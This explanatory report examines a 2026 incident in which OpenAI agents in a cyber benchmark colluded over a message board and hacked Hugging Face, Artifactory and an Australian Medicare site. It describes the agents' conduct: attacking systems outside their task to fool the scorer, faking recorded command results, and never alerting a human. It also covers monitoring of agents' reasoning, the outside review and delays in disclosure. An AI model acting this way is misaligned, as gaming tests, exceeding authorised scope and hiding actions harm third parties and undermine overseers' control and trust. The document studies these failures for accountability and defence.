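JFrog coped with OpenAI's reports because it is a large company with a security team and paying customers, and because OpenAI helped test the patches. All the flaws JFrog has credited to OpenAI have fixes, partly because companies normally leave unfixed flaws out of their advisories.

Volunteer projects are in a much worse position. The best public count is still the Cloud Security Alliance's from June, when maintainers had fixed about 6% of the flaws disclosed to them under Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Many of those reports were only weeks old, so the share has probably risen since. But AI can produce new reports faster than maintainers can check the old ones, and each report takes a person's time even when it is wrong or trivial.

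The Glasswing and Wiz figures describe different delays, and AI has so far done more to expose them than to shorten them. The maintainers in Glasswing hadn't yet written most of the patches, whereas JFrog had written its patches but about half of its customers in Wiz's scans hadn't installed them. Releasing patches faster does little for such customers and may make their work harder. A customer on Artifactory's newest branch who wanted every published fix had to upgrade four times between 27 July and 28 August, while JFrog's cloud customers didn't have to do anything.

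## 21 July to 26 August 2026: what was published and who checked it

On 21 July, OpenAI admitted its role in the break-in, a day after it connected its own investigation with Hugging Face's. It added to its account four times over the next five weeks, during which Hugging Face published its own detailed timeline. On 26 August, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, also published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), produced with the AI safety group Redwood Research.

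| Date | Publication | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| **21 July** | OpenAI's first post | OpenAI's models were responsible and had been looking for answers to ExploitGym |
| **27 July** | Hugging Face's technical timeline | The attack ran from 9 to 13 July; about 17,600 recovered actions; the Anthropic models that had refused to help |
| **28 July** | Update to OpenAI's post | The main model was an internal prototype; the package server was Artifactory; agents had used four accounts on four other services |
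| **29 July** | Second update to OpenAI's post | CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood were checking parts of the investigation |
| **5 August** | OpenAI's talk at Black Hat, a security conference | Agents had been exchanging messages since May and had attacked OpenAI's own systems until 19 July |
| **26 August** | OpenAI's technical report (37 pages) and a summary | The full sequence of events, the missed warnings and the planned changes |
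| **26 August** | METR and Redwood's report (91 pages) | The number of agents, their reasoning and their motives |

On 29 July, Hugging Face also corrected its timeline to make clear that the agents had hacked a customer's application on Modal, not Modal itself, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

### New evidence and earlier omissions

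On 21 July, OpenAI blamed GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". The latter phrase suggested a product about to go on sale, but a week later OpenAI wrote that the model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. OpenAI presumably knew this all along, so it was correcting its wording rather than reporting a new finding.

The agents that regained control of Artifactory on 19 July ran on a different internal model, from the same family as OpenAI's next product, Astra. This became public only in August. OpenAI had written in July that no model planned for upcoming release took part in exploiting Hugging Face. The new detail made that statement less reassuring, but it was still accurate, because this model attacked OpenAI's systems and wasn't meant for release either.

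OpenAI presented the four accounts on other services as findings of its continuing review. The agents used one account to relay traffic and one to store data, and only read from the other two. OpenAI's responders had found the storage account by 20 July, before its first post, but OpenAI doesn't say when it found the other three. It may have withheld the discovery because some of the stolen material in the storage account was still public. It could still have disclosed, without naming the service, that its agents had used other people's accounts.

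OpenAI's first post mentioned a combination of models but not that separate agents had worked together. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) shows how people understood the post. OpenAI already knew about the cooperation by then, because its responders had seen agents leaving each other messages in June. It probably learned the number of agents later, since it was still collecting the relevant transcripts in mid-August.

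The Record noted that OpenAI's first post also left out which data the agents had accessed, how long they had access before anyone noticed, and which software they had broken through.

### What the outside reviewers could see

CrowdStrike worked alongside OpenAI's outside lawyers to check OpenAI's understanding of what the agents had done in both companies' networks and to third parties, and to help identify improvements. Companies often arrange such work through lawyers because this can keep the findings confidential. OpenAI has not disclosed the fee, the data CrowdStrike saw or any disagreements CrowdStrike had, so outsiders have only OpenAI's account of what CrowdStrike confirmed.

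METR and Redwood had a narrower task, but they published their findings and described their terms. Two METR researchers and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had agreed to answer seven questions:

- which models took part;
- what instructions the agents had;
- what the agents did, and in what order;
- how the agents reasoned;
- whether they hid their actions;
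- whether they worked together;
- whether the benchmark itself contributed, a question that OpenAI asked them to add.

METR took no fee. It did accept free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, which it valued at about $400,000.

The reviewers started with about 80 transcripts of agents' work, including their written reasoning, and soon had about 285. OpenAI had selected these, so the reviewers tested whether they were complete. They randomly sampled the agents' messages and checked whether the transcripts included the agent that wrote each one. For 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, they found the agent in only three cases. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then invited the reviewers back and gave them almost 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search. METR estimates that the final collection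 of about 1,300 covers a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

This exchange is the best evidence that the review was more than a formality. The reviewers found a large gap in their data, and OpenAI mostly filled it. OpenAI also switched off its cyber filters for the reviewers after the filters interfered with their analysis. Hugging Face had run into the same problem with Anthropic's models in July.

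The reviewers couldn't read that much text in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents missed data, invented differences between two sets of transcripts and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the analysis agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR caught that error but expects it missed others, and can't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol misled it on purpose.

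The review also left out much of what happened. It officially covered 26 June to 13 July, but almost everything the reviewers read dated from 7 July or later. They did not examine the events in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, how well the safeguards worked, or whether OpenAI's repairs were adequate. METR and OpenAI published their reports on the same day, but the reviewers had not seen OpenAI's beforehand, so the timing doesn't mean that METR endorsed it.

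According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had said that for a thorough investigation, investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. At OpenAI, METR got the interviews and nearly complete transcripts. It could not run the research model, to which OpenAI had restricted access, and its remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

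OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report. It allowed 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning and had METR paraphrase the rest. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it. But METR acknowledges that it made some editorial decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting reviewers in future.

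A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* accused OpenAI of demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates air crashes, and a law requiring it if companies refuse. The comparison is fair, because an airline can't choose which parts of a crash investigators may study. But METR had no legal power to demand more access, and OpenAI could have refused to give any outsider access.

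### What the agents wanted

METR counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI said in July that the models were trying to steal test solutions. METR concluded that most of them already had a way to cheat and attacked Hugging Face mainly to avoid being caught by the automated scorer.

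ExploitGym contains many tasks that may have no solution. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret value for any task without doing the task. But they believed the scorer would also check how they got the value, so they looked for ways to fool the scorer and hoped to find its code or records of earlier test runs at Hugging Face.

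METR's analysis agents sorted the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour. Getting information about the scorer or access to it was cited by 97, and getting solutions or records of other attempts by 89. When the analysis agents picked one main reason for each agent, about 60% fell under the scorer and 30% under solutions or records. METR didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and the two motives overlap, since a record of a successful attempt could help with either. The figures support METR's conclusion but don't disprove OpenAI's original explanation.

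In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI still called looking up solutions a primary driver, but acknowledged that most agents already had the right value and were worrying about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent got its answer, so the worry was groundless and the attack on Hugging Face couldn't have improved any agent's score.

METR also found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. This contradicts Forlini's suggestion in the press on 29 July that the models may not have considered their work cheating. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but carried on because the task was impossible and "peers doing it". None of the agents alerted a human, and METR found only three to six that considered it.

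### Where the accounts agree

| Claim | Source | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents got in through malicious datasets** | Hugging Face, OpenAI, METR | Strong, because Hugging Face had established this before it knew who was responsible |
| **Agents lost access to Hugging Face on 13 July** | Hugging Face, OpenAI, METR | Strong, because Hugging Face's records and the agents' transcripts match |
| **The research model did most of the work** | OpenAI, METR | Fairly strong, though METR relied on data from OpenAI |
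| **Agents only read from two of the four outside accounts** | OpenAI | No published outside check |
| **The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data** | OpenAI | No published outside check |
| **Present monitoring would have given over a day's warning** | OpenAI | No published outside check |

Agreement between Hugging Face and METR is stronger evidence than agreement between OpenAI and METR, because Hugging Face had its own logs, whereas METR depended on OpenAI for every transcript. Hugging Face's notice of 16 July was independent of OpenAI, but OpenAI contributed to the Hugging Face timeline of 27 July.

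OpenAI and METR seem to disagree about whether agents' tampering affected the logs. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had faked the recorded result of a command. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both can be right only if those logs differ from the transcripts that METR received, and OpenAI doesn't say whether they do. The fakes that METR noticed were small, obvious tests, so they don't undermine its main findings, but it could have missed subtler ones.

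OpenAI's most reassuring claim is that its new monitoring system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The system uses software to read agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, which OpenAI did not do for the July tests.

This is plausible, because the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so the system may do worse on behaviour that OpenAI hasn't seen before. OpenAI also gives no figure for false alarms, and staff may start to dismiss alerts if the system pages them constantly. An alert also doesn't stop an attack by itself, as the one on 27 June showed. Under the new rules, responders to the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule may matter more than the extra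 day if responders follow it.

OpenAI also reported that agents were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it gave them the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. OpenAI designed and ran that experiment itself after the incident. METR did not test OpenAI's safeguards but thought the filters on customers' requests would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

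### Complaints about the first post

Several security specialists thought OpenAI had turned an embarrassing failure into an advertisement. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, called the first post "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. Heather Ceylan, head of security at the software company Box, said both companies came out looking good, OpenAI by showing off a frightening capability and Hugging Face by promoting openness. Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a Bavarian media lab, objected that talk of an AI "going rogue" moves the blame from the company to the model.

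The critics had a point about the post's tone. OpenAI described a partnership in the title, praised its models' "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and encouraged readers to apply for access to them. But it also took responsibility one day after finding the link, when it could have waited for its lawyers to finish. Hutchins's more serious complaint, which OpenAI's own August report largely confirmed, was that OpenAI ran dangerous tests with poor isolation and too little monitoring.

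Others wanted more information. Forlini (2026) reported on 24 July, in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a policy centre at Georgetown University, had asked for far more detail so that others could learn from the case. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted a detailed transcript and asked whether a top-level agent had known what its subordinates were doing. Greenblatt posted 13 points to investigate, including whether the models had colluded. Five days later he was at OpenAI looking into these questions.

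OpenAI had never set up the chain of command implied in Schulman's question. The agents were separate test runs, and some took charge of others only after making contact. The public still has only excerpts of the transcript.

OpenAI said it released preliminary findings on 21 July to help defenders understand the attack and what models could now do, and held back the rest until it had finished a review with outside advisers and its board's safety committee. Greg Brockman, its president, told reporters that the company was still trying to understand everything that had happened. That justifies waiting to publish the count of agents and the analysis of their motives, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI took two weeks to disclose that separate agents had cooperated, which defenders needed to know to prepare for similar attacks.

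Even the August report had gaps. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI never published the prompt it had given the agents and published almost entirely text, while Hugging Face included code and evidence from its systems. METR partly addressed the missing prompt, reporting that the instructions told each agent to use only the assigned flaw and warned that an agent using any other method would fail.

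## July to December 2026: shared defence, open models and controlled access

OpenAI had already admitted Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber when it announced on 21 July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face. It said it was helping Hugging Face's teams use OpenAI's models to improve their defences. Neither company has since published any results or said in general terms what Hugging Face uses the models for.

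### What the membership covered

OpenAI didn't say which level of access it gave Hugging Face. By July the programme ranged from GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals to GPT-5.5-Cyber, and according to daily.dev it had included an invitation-only tier for advanced research since February. At the middle level, the model would read Hugging Face's code and check its patches, but it would refuse to attack a live website. Hugging Face had just closed several security holes, and only the top level suited the obvious next step of attacking its own repaired servers to test the fixes.

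It is also unclear whether Hugging Face got access to models that OpenAI hadn't released. In its July story on OpenAI's admission, Help Net Security wrote that the access covered both released and unreleased models, but OpenAI has mentioned only "our models' capabilities". The research model behind most of the attack almost certainly wasn't part of the offer, since OpenAI shut it down within days and locked away its parameters.

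Under the programme's usual terms, only a member's own staff may use the models, and only for the member's own security work. Hugging Face could therefore search its dataset service for more flaws, but it couldn't give the platform's users access to the models. According to NVIDIA, there are more than 18 million of these users, sharing over 3 million models. The membership protects them only to the extent that it makes Hugging Face's own servers safer.

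### Delangue's two requests

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration in the 21 July announcement. Four days later, after meeting OpenAI executives, he publicly asked for the details of the hack to be released for others to study and for $100 million worth of computing power for defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). Hugging Face's users would use the computing power to build defences "with the best open and closed models", as quoted in The Indian Express' *‘Unprecedented event’*.

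An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the meeting and promised a technical report, but did not respond to either request. As of 27 July, OpenAI had agreed to neither, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*.

OpenAI later granted part of Delangue's first request, which was for the agents' traces, the full record of what each agent did. It gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts and published its own long report, but the public got only excerpts. In CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), an interview broadcast on 2 August, Delangue said he wanted more than a summary because the traces would show what the engineers had asked for and each step the agents then took. Outsiders could then judge whether a person, the surrounding system or the model was at fault.

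More readers would also have helped check METR's work, because its researchers left most of the reading to AI. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called that AI analysis "very credulous" in the Indian Express article *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

OpenAI has good reasons not to publish the raw files. They contain working attacks on Artifactory, which many companies had still not patched in September, and credentials belonging to Hugging Face and to strangers. But OpenAI could release far more than it did by removing that material or by showing the files to a larger number of vetted researchers. Outsiders have recovered some of the record without OpenAI's help. In September, the startup Parse and other researchers published nearly a million web links that the agents had created during the attack, according to DT Next's *How OpenAI’s Rogue AI Agents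 Tried to Trick a Robot Detector*. OpenAI said it hadn't had a chance to review their report, but that the activity matched what it was already investigating.

OpenAI has not publicly answered Delangue's request for $100 million, and didn't mention it when setting out its response to the incident on 26 August. The sum is ten times what OpenAI committed to defenders in February and equals the most Anthropic offered in credits through Project Glasswing. JFrog had estimated that the July events used 3 million GPU hours. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, that is $9 million, so Delangue was asking for about 11 times the computing power used in the attack.

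The cost to OpenAI would probably be less than $100 million, since its normal prices presumably include a profit. The harder problem is deciding who gets the computing power. OpenAI vets the people who use its less restricted models, but anyone can open a Hugging Face account. OpenAI could have avoided this problem by funding named projects, as it already did with Patch the Planet, which would have met the purpose of the request without giving unfiltered models to people it hadn't vetted.

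### Help from the company that broke in

In its July story, Help Net Security wrote that the membership settled the matter between the two companies, but the victim asked for $100 million four days later. Neither company has announced a legal settlement. Delangue said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, and TechSpot described his requests as an alternative to legal action.

Both companies had reasons to stay out of court. Fortune (2026) noted on 7 August that the law was unclear on whether OpenAI's agents counted as an extension of the company, so a lawsuit would have been risky for Hugging Face. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Fortune expected its handling of the break-in to affect the share price. OpenAI therefore had much to gain from a friendly joint announcement and gave up little by providing access to its models.

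This makes access a poor substitute for compensation. Access is useful to the victim, but it also gives the company at fault a new customer and a quote thanking it. It does nothing for the other people whose accounts the agents used, such as the owners of the 14 leaked Hugging Face tokens or the customer whose application the agents took over on Modal.

Hugging Face also became more dependent on OpenAI. It already needed OpenAI's records to learn what the agents had taken. As a member of the programme, it would also send OpenAI questions about its own weak points. OpenAI monitors members' use of its models and may suspend a member whenever it thinks this is necessary. A victim in that position may hesitate to publicly criticise or sue the provider, even if the provider never makes a threat.

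The best argument for accepting OpenAI's help is that refusing it would have left Hugging Face worse defended because of someone else's mistake. OpenAI knew how its agents had got in, and its models had just found flaws that Hugging Face's staff had missed. Hugging Face also had an alternative in GLM-5.2, the open-weight model it had used for its investigation. That made it much easier for Delangue to accept the access and still make public demands.

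Few victims have an alternative like that. For those without one, the company at fault could set the length of the access in advance, agree to end it early only for misuse, and state in writing that accepting help doesn't waive any legal claim. It could also pay for an independent forensic firm, so that the victim doesn't have to show its weaknesses to the company that exploited them.

### Nvidia buys the platform

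On 3 September, Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, announced that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Hugging Face had refused a $500 million investment from Nvidia the year before. The investment would have made Nvidia its largest minority shareholder, and the founders wanted to keep the platform independent. Delangue didn't confirm the offer, but said he had become convinced over the summer that Nvidia was "the perfect home".

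Nvidia promised that Hugging Face would stay open to every model, cloud and chip, and that nobody would need Nvidia hardware to use it. According to DW, the founders and the whole company will stay on, and Delangue said they would keep running the platform independently.

Eric Hartford, who created the open-weight model Dolphin, told Forlini that he still expects Nvidia to tilt the platform towards its own chips. Hugging Face maintains Transformers, a software library that developers use to load and run new models. If Transformers supports Nvidia's chips first or best, model makers will design for those chips without being told to. Hartford's argument is about incentives, and he didn't accuse Hugging Face of having been unfair so far. US Department of Justice officials have raised a similar concern, asking whether Nvidia would gain control of a main channel for distributing AI, according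 to *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters story published by NDTV. Such questions are routine in large mergers and may not lead to any action.

The purchase also affects how much weight to give Hugging Face's views on open models. Nvidia's biggest customers are designing their own chips, and Forlini reports that Nvidia sees open-weight models as a core source of future revenue, since companies that run models on their own machines need chips. Hugging Face published its first notice about the refusals seven weeks before the deal, so the sale doesn't discredit that notice, although Nvidia had been an investor since 2023. From September, however, Hugging Face was campaigning for open models on the same side as a buyer that profits from them.

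Nvidia has also invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. If the deal closes, Nvidia will own Hugging Face and a stake in the company that broke into Hugging Face, so it will have a reason to prefer that the break-in be resolved with little publicity.

The deal was still pending when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November. Huang had campaigned for open-weight models, and it is unclear whether his successor will. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (2026) reports that Delangue said Hugging Face would keep fighting for open-source AI, but gives no details about the deal's status or any talks with the interim chief executive, Colette Kress. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. Until then, Hugging Face remains a separate company, and the promises of neutrality are untested.

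### Astra and the new restrictions

While Hugging Face argued for openness, OpenAI was preparing a model that it considered too dangerous to release in full. On 1 September, it classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" cyber level, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. ITPro reported OpenAI's finding that Astra could "develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels". OpenAI had first treated a model as "High" seven months earlier.

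OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI plans to widen access and loosen the filters through Daybreak, its set of security tools and partnerships. Hugging Face is a member of Trusted Access for Cyber, but that programme was open to thousands of people, so membership alone doesn't make Hugging Face one of those testers.

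This was a change for OpenAI, which had objected in the spring to a developer deciding centrally who gets to defend themselves. Anthropic had first given Mythos to organisations it picked, but in October it included the model in a tier for which any individual or organisation can apply. The two companies had roughly swapped positions on access, probably because Anthropic was opening up an older model while OpenAI was restricting a new one. Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September, four weeks after releasing a smaller model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber.

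Vetting can't deal with every danger of a model like Astra. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its task, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An honest defender with looser filters could therefore accidentally attack someone else's systems, much as OpenAI did in July. In late September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

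A provider can use identity checks to verify who is asking for access, but not whether the agent will stop where it should. Defenders who get the fuller version therefore need to isolate it and limit what it can reach. A small volunteer project may be less able to do this than a bank.

### What a lead of four to seven months allows

Restricting access to a hosted model delays attackers only until they can download an equally capable one. In July, the AI Security Institute estimated that two leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best models on cyber tasks. In February, it had estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months. If capability here means the length of task a model can complete, a model four months behind can still handle tasks about 55% as long as the leading model can, and one seven months behind can handle tasks about 36% as long.

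If the same gap holds for Astra, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between early January and early April 2027. A defender who got the full model only in early December would have lost three months of the head start and had one to four months left. A slow application process therefore helps attackers even if none of them gets access through it.

The time also has to cover several jobs in a row. Suppose defenders get a model on day 0 and have found, checked and reported a flaw by day 30. The table shows how long customers would then have to install a patch before attackers can download an equally good model, counting four months as 120 days and seven as 210.

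| Time the software maker takes | Patch comes out | Time left with a four-month gap | Time left with a seven-month gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **32 days**, as JFrog took for one of Oligo's reports | Day 62 | 58 days | 148 days |
| **45 days**, CERT/CC's deadline | Day 75 | 45 days | 135 days |
| **90 days**, a common deadline | Day 120 | None | 90 days |
| **120 days**, VulnCheck's deadline | Day 150 | None; the model arrives 30 days before the patch | 60 days |

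A 90-day deadline uses up the whole lead if the gap is four months. Even the timing in the fastest row is tight, given that 59% of the Artifactory servers that Wiz scanned were still vulnerable to one flaw six weeks after JFrog's notice. A maker that wants to give its customers 60 days to install a patch would have only 30 days from the report to write and test it.

These figures are also too generous. An attacker doesn't need a model as good as Astra to find an easy flaw, so attackers will find some flaws earlier. Once a patch is out, they may need only days, as they did with the critical Artifactory flaw. The gap protects customers for months while a flaw is secret, but very little after the maker publishes the fix.

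The best use of the lead is therefore to find and fix as many flaws as possible before anyone else knows about them, and to prepare customers to install the patches within days. Cloud providers can fix flaws and install the patches themselves on their own servers. Companies that run their own copies of the software need tested upgrade procedures before a patch arrives, and a way to block the vulnerable feature until they can install the patch. Software makers could also tell customers the date of an important release in advance, without describing the flaw, so that staff are available to install it.

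The estimate covers two models at one moment, and the gap could grow or shrink. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to match Mythos within 6 to 12 months. In August, OpenAI wrote that open models would "soon" have abilities comparable to those in the July attack. Neither company gave a firm date, but a software maker would be unwise to count on having more than a few months.

### The case for open weights

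The best argument for open-weight models is Hugging Face's experience in July, when a downloaded model did the work that hosted models had refused to do. Delangue told Fortune that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers and that open source is the fastest way to give those capabilities to everybody, including small companies.

A week after OpenAI's first notice, a group of companies tried to turn this into policy. Help Net Security's *Tech giants form alliance to put open AI in cyber defenders’ hands* (2026) describes the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia formed with 26 other founding members, including Hugging Face. The alliance wants companies and governments to have models and agent tools that they can inspect, change and run on their own infrastructure. Microsoft, Cisco and the Linux Foundation joined too. All three were already partners in Project Glasswing, and OpenAI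 had let Cisco put its models in security products, so they evidently didn't think they had to choose between open and controlled models.

Two benefits of running an open-weight model locally don't depend on how good the model is. One is privacy, because a company can keep logs containing stolen credentials on its own systems. The other is continued access. A hosted provider can suspend an account, change its filters or withdraw a model, but a company that had already downloaded an open-weight model could have kept using it through a dispute like the one that blocked Anthropic's Fable in June.

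Open weights also let others improve a model. Delangue told CBS that Hugging Face had used "the American version of a Chinese model", a version of GLM-5.2 that Nvidia had modified. He argued that this makes open models safe wherever they come from. That claim is too strong, because modifying a model doesn't necessarily remove a hidden backdoor, and the same freedom lets an attacker train the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

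Delangue argues more broadly that the danger comes from powerful attackers facing weak defenders, so giving both sides the same tools makes the world safer. This would be more convincing if both sides could use the tools equally fast. An attacker needs only one working flaw and can use it the same day, while a defender has to find the flaw, fix it and then wait for thousands of customers to install the patch. Giving both sides a better model may therefore widen the attacker's advantage, at least until the old flaws are gone.

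He would presumably reply that attackers will get such models anyway, so withholding them only weakens defenders. Whether that is right depends on how far open models lag behind the restricted ones. If the lag is four months regardless of what anyone does, restrictions help a maker that needs 90 days to write a patch only a little, and help a company that can fix its own servers in a week much more.

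### The case for control

A developer cannot withdraw a model from people who have already downloaded it. OpenAI could shut down the research model in July, along with a related version it had at first overlooked, because it had never released the weights. If the model had been on Hugging Face, OpenAI could have removed the page but not the copies on other people's machines.

Once the weights are released, the developer also can't see what users ask, block a dangerous answer or close the account of someone who lied about having permission. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests before releasing it, but users can undo this with further training. The safeguards that OpenAI relies on for Astra, such as filters and monitoring, mostly run outside the model, so they would not come with the weights.

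Supporters of open models have a strong counterargument because a closed model carried out the July attack. OpenAI could apply whatever controls it wanted to the model, and it had switched several off. In its statement for the alliance, Nvidia acknowledged that people can misuse open models and strip their safeguards, but said such risks are "not unique to open systems". Delangue told CBS that the break-in proved that preventing releases "doesn't really work", since an unreleased model was responsible.

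The first point is right, but Delangue's conclusion doesn't follow from it. Limits on release prevent misuse by outsiders, but they can't stop a developer from losing control of its own test. Preventing that requires better isolation and monitoring inside the company. The July attack shows that controlled access isn't enough, though it doesn't show that the world would have been safer if anyone could have run the research model without filters.

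Cost still protects against some attackers. Running GLM-5.2 takes a large server, and the July agents used far more computing power than most criminals can afford, though a government or a large criminal group may already be able to afford it. This protection is temporary, because hardware gets cheaper and developers fit similar abilities into smaller models.

### Between open and closed

One compromise is staged release, in which the developer first gives vetted defenders access to a hosted model, then offers it to everyone with filters, and finally publishes the weights. By the AI Security Institute's estimate, a developer that waited seven months to publish the weights would give attackers little they couldn't already download, while defenders would gain a model they could keep.

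This plan has two problems. Other developers could build on the published weights, so the release might speed up open models and shorten the lead for the next generation. The fixed date could also arrive before anyone has repaired the flaws the model can find. A better rule would tie each stage to progress on patching, for example by waiting until makers have fixed most of the serious flaws defenders reported and most customers have installed the fixes. The developer would then have a reason to help pay for repairs. But if patching went as slowly as it did in 2026, the weights might never come out, and supporters of open models would reasonably suspect that this was the intention.

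A developer could instead give the weights only to vetted organisations, which would run the model on their own machines. That would have solved Hugging Face's privacy problem, and no provider could have blocked its requests during an emergency. But the intruder had administrator rights and might have been able to copy a model stored on Hugging Face's clusters. An organisation would need to keep the weights on separate, well-guarded machines, which rules out many of the small teams that open models are supposed to help.

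It may be more practical for defenders to keep an open-weight model ready for emergencies and apply for controlled access to the strongest models for planned searches for unknown flaws. GLM-5.2 was good enough to analyse Hugging Face's logs, although it wasn't the strongest model available. Searching a large product for unknown flaws benefits much more from the strongest model, but a company can usually wait two days for approval to use it. A model that explains attack code well will also be of some use to an attacker, but attackers can already download GLM-5.2, so a defender who keeps a copy doesn't add to that risk.

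## July to December 2026: other breaches and the duty to notify

On 20 July, the day it found the evidence, OpenAI told Hugging Face that OpenAI agents were probably behind the break-in. OpenAI took much longer to notify the Australian government of another breach. On 19 June (18 June in the US), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some data that wasn't public. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August but didn't tell the government until 10 September.

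### Why Australia waited 83 days

Three of OpenAI's notices have well-documented dates. The Medicare dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages that a minister released on 23 November.

| | JFrog | Hugging Face | Medicare website |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Breach** | 26 June, on OpenAI's own copy of Artifactory | 11 July | 19 June |
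| **OpenAI's discovery** | 5 July | 20 July | By 12 August |
| **Notice from OpenAI** | 6 July | 20 July | 10 September |
| **Public disclosure** | 27 July, by JFrog | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 23 September, by the prime minister |
| **Breach to notice** | 10 days | 9 days | 83 days |
| **Discovery to notice** | 1 day | Same day | At least 29 days |
| **Help from OpenAI** | Reproducing the flaws and testing patches | Access to its models for defence | A briefing and evidence, later an apology and support for cyber defences |

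OpenAI apparently didn't know about the breach for the first 54 days of the 83-day delay in Australia's case. It found the breach in a review of billions of past agent runs, which it began after the Hugging Face break-in. Better monitoring in June might have shortened that first part of the delay.

OpenAI chose to wait the other 29 days. In October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He conceded that it should have informed those affected much sooner, even with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

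Investigating first is reasonable if it takes a day or two, since a false alarm would waste the victim's time. But little in OpenAI's eventual email seems to have needed a month's work. OpenAI wrote that the model had found a way to run instructions on the server without a password, had read parts of some program files and settings, and had created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed patient records or credentials. It could have reported the server access as soon as it confirmed it, and followed up about patient records later.

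By 20 July, Hugging Face had already found the intruder and told the public, and OpenAI needed its help to cancel stolen credentials. So OpenAI's speed in that case is weak evidence of how it treats a victim that hasn't noticed a breach. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email.

JFrog also heard quickly, probably because OpenAI already had a procedure for reporting software flaws. OpenAI seems to have used much the same procedure for Medicare, where it worked poorly. It reported a "security vulnerability" by email to an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours. Staff finished confirming the flaw on 15 September and took the website offline at 6 pm that day.

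A daily inbox check is adequate for tips about flaws, but a report that an intruder has already used one should be read sooner. OpenAI could have telephoned the agency or contacted the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's digital intelligence agency. The directorate didn't hear about the breach from the Australian side until 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard four days later, so Australia's own procedures also added to the delay.

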